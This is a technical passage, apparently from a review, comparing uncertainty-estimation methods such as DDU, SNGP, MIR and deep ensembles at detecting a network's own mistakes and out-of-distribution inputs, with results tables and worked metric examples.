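Hofman and colleagues found the same pattern more widely. Total uncertainty consistently worked better than epistemic uncertainty on the tabular data, and at least as well on CIFAR-10. They suggest this is because aleatoric uncertainty is high near class boundaries, where labels are useful. They add that the problem may be how epistemic uncertainty is currently estimated, rather than the idea of using it.

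### Predicting a network's own mistakes

Whether an input is OOD does not depend on the model, so *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu et al., 2022) also tests whether wrong predictions get higher uncertainty than correct ones as the inputs gradually change. The paper calls this calibration, although it concerns only the order of the scores, not whether stated probabilities match real frequencies.

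They trained ResNet-50 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and tested them on images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and motion blur, at five levels of severity. They also trained networks to label every pixel of a street scene and tested them on corrupted versions of Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs, and on scenes from the driving simulator CARLA in which the sun gradually set or the rain grew heavier.

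The table gives the AUROC for telling wrong predictions from correct ones. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times, with different random parts switched off each time. MIR is an earlier method by some of the same researchers. It fits Gaussians to the features as DDU does, but prevents collapse by training the network to keep enough information to reconstruct its input.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Cityscapes | CARLA |
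|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | – | – | – |
| PostNet | 0.784 | 0.743 | – | – |
| MIR | 0.790 | 0.726 | 0.729 | 0.744 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |

DDU's density was the worst score for detecting the network's own mistakes on both classification datasets and in CARLA, and was barely better than the worst on Cityscapes. In CARLA it was slightly worse than guessing, so pixels the network labelled wrongly tended to have a higher density than those it labelled correctly. The same kinds of method were competitive at OOD detection in the same study, so a score can work well for detecting OOD inputs even if it is poor at detecting the network's mistakes.

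Postels and colleagues also used a second measure, which starts from a curve. For each fraction q of the predictions, taken from the least uncertain upwards, F(q) is the accuracy within that fraction, and F_R(q) is the accuracy that a random order would give. With N predictions, the measure is

AULC = −1 + (1/N) Σ_i F(q_i) / F_R(q_i)

divided by the value that a perfect order would reach. A random order scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

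Suppose a network makes four predictions that, from least to most uncertain, are correct, wrong, correct and wrong. The values of F are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2, while F_R is always 1/2. The AULC is 0.33, compared with 0.58 for a perfect order, so the final score is 0.57. The AUROC for the same order is 0.75. The final score is lower here because it gives extra weight to mistakes among the least uncertain predictions. DDU's final score was 0.44 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.71 for softmax entropy, and −0.04 in CARLA.

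They attribute this to the features containing much information that is irrelevant to whether a prediction is correct. Blur can move an image far from the training features without changing its predicted class, and an image close to the training features can still lie on a class boundary, which DDU's density does not take into account. The test is also somewhat unfair to DDU, which uses softmax entropy to measure ambiguity. However, anyone who replaces softmax entropy with density as a general warning of errors will encounter this weakness.

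Postels and colleagues conclude that SNGP is the only single-network method that consistently beats softmax entropy, and they note that it is also the only one that derives its uncertainty from the predicted probabilities. In their results, SNGP beats softmax entropy on three of the four datasets. On CARLA, softmax entropy is ahead by only 0.001.

DDU's failure in CARLA can't be due to Gaussians alone, because MIR used the same kind of density model there and reached 0.744. The features must account for part of the difference. The result is weaker evidence about ordinary classification, because both methods had to be adapted to street scenes by fitting Gaussians at each location in a coarse feature map and interpolating the scores to single pixels.

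PostNet also seems to be limited by how few feature dimensions it can use. Postels and colleagues report that its flows trained stably only with about ten dimensions or fewer, and that this already reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 52%, compared with 61% for the ordinary network. Hofman and colleagues gave PostNet 16 dimensions for the thousand classes of ImageNet. That may be too few to separate the familiar classes from each other, let alone from unfamiliar ones.

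A method that protects against feature collapse should give better uncertainty estimates as the protection gets stronger. Postels and colleagues tested this by training small networks on handwritten digits, varying the strength of each method's constraint, and then rotating the test digits by up to 180 degrees. For MIR, stronger constraints went with better estimates, with a rank correlation of 0.96. For DUQ, the correlation was −0.83, so a stronger gradient penalty went with worse estimates. For DDU, the correlation was weak, with an absolute value of 0.43.

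The paper attributes the poor result to the reliance on Euclidean distance between images, which is plausible. But the experiment is not a strong test of spectral normalisation, because the paper describes the networks as ordinary multilayer perceptrons, which lack the bypass connections needed for a lower bound on distances. Rotation also makes some of the errors doubtful, because a 6 turned by 180 degrees looks like a 9.

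In favourable conditions, density can indicate where a model makes mistakes. Hofman and colleagues compare variants of PostNet for graphs, which classify linked points, on a small artificial dataset built from clusters. In one variant, uncertainty was high between the clusters, where data was sparse, and every misclassified point lay there. In another, uncertainty was spread more evenly and was less informative about errors. One small dataset of this kind can't show how often the favourable case occurs.

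### What an AUROC can and cannot show

If a system will face unfamiliar inputs similar to the OOD images in a test, a high AUROC is useful evidence that the score will detect them. DDU's CIFAR-10 results are solid evidence of this kind because two groups obtained them with different networks. The ImageNet results show that such evidence carries over poorly to other training data and OOD images.

The usual datasets also contain too few ambiguous images to distinguish epistemic uncertainty from total uncertainty. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that predictive entropy is a good measure of epistemic uncertainty when aleatoric uncertainty is low for every image. This helps explain why the ensemble's predictive entropy did better than its mutual information on two of the three datasets in the first table.

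Hofman and colleagues checked the amount of uncertainty, which AUROC doesn't measure, using datasets in which several people had labelled each image. The proportions of these people's votes approximate the true class probabilities. The proportions for every class fell within the credal wrapper's limits in 3% of microscope images of mouse bone, 23% of magnetic resonance scans and 30% of images of artificial shapes. The credal wrapper was still among the best methods at OOD detection on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

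These percentages probably understate the wrapper's performance. When all the annotators agree, the check requires at least one of the ten networks to give the class they chose a probability of at least 0.995. The bone images had about 15 votes each, so the observed proportions are rough estimates. Still, the gap is wide enough to show that a method can rank inputs very well while its limits usually miss the observed proportions. A density score doesn't provide limits that could be checked this way.

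These studies mostly use image and tabular data. For large language models, the *probly* package generates several answers to the same prompt and measures how much they differ in meaning, without estimating the density of hidden states. Hofman and colleagues report how fast this method runs but not how well it detects errors, so their benchmark provides no evidence about density in language models.

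A more direct test of epistemic uncertainty is to supply the missing data and see whether the score falls. Hofman and colleagues did this with simulated loan applications and a forest of ten decision trees that learned from one application at a time. The first 2,000 applications came from people aged 40 or over with high salaries. The applications then suddenly switched to younger, poorer people, while the rule for approving loans stayed the same. The trees' epistemic uncertainty jumped and then fell as they saw examples of the new group, while aleatoric uncertainty stayed high. When the applicants changed gradually over 1,000 steps, epistemic uncertainty hardly changed, presumably because the trees were learning about the new group as it arrived.
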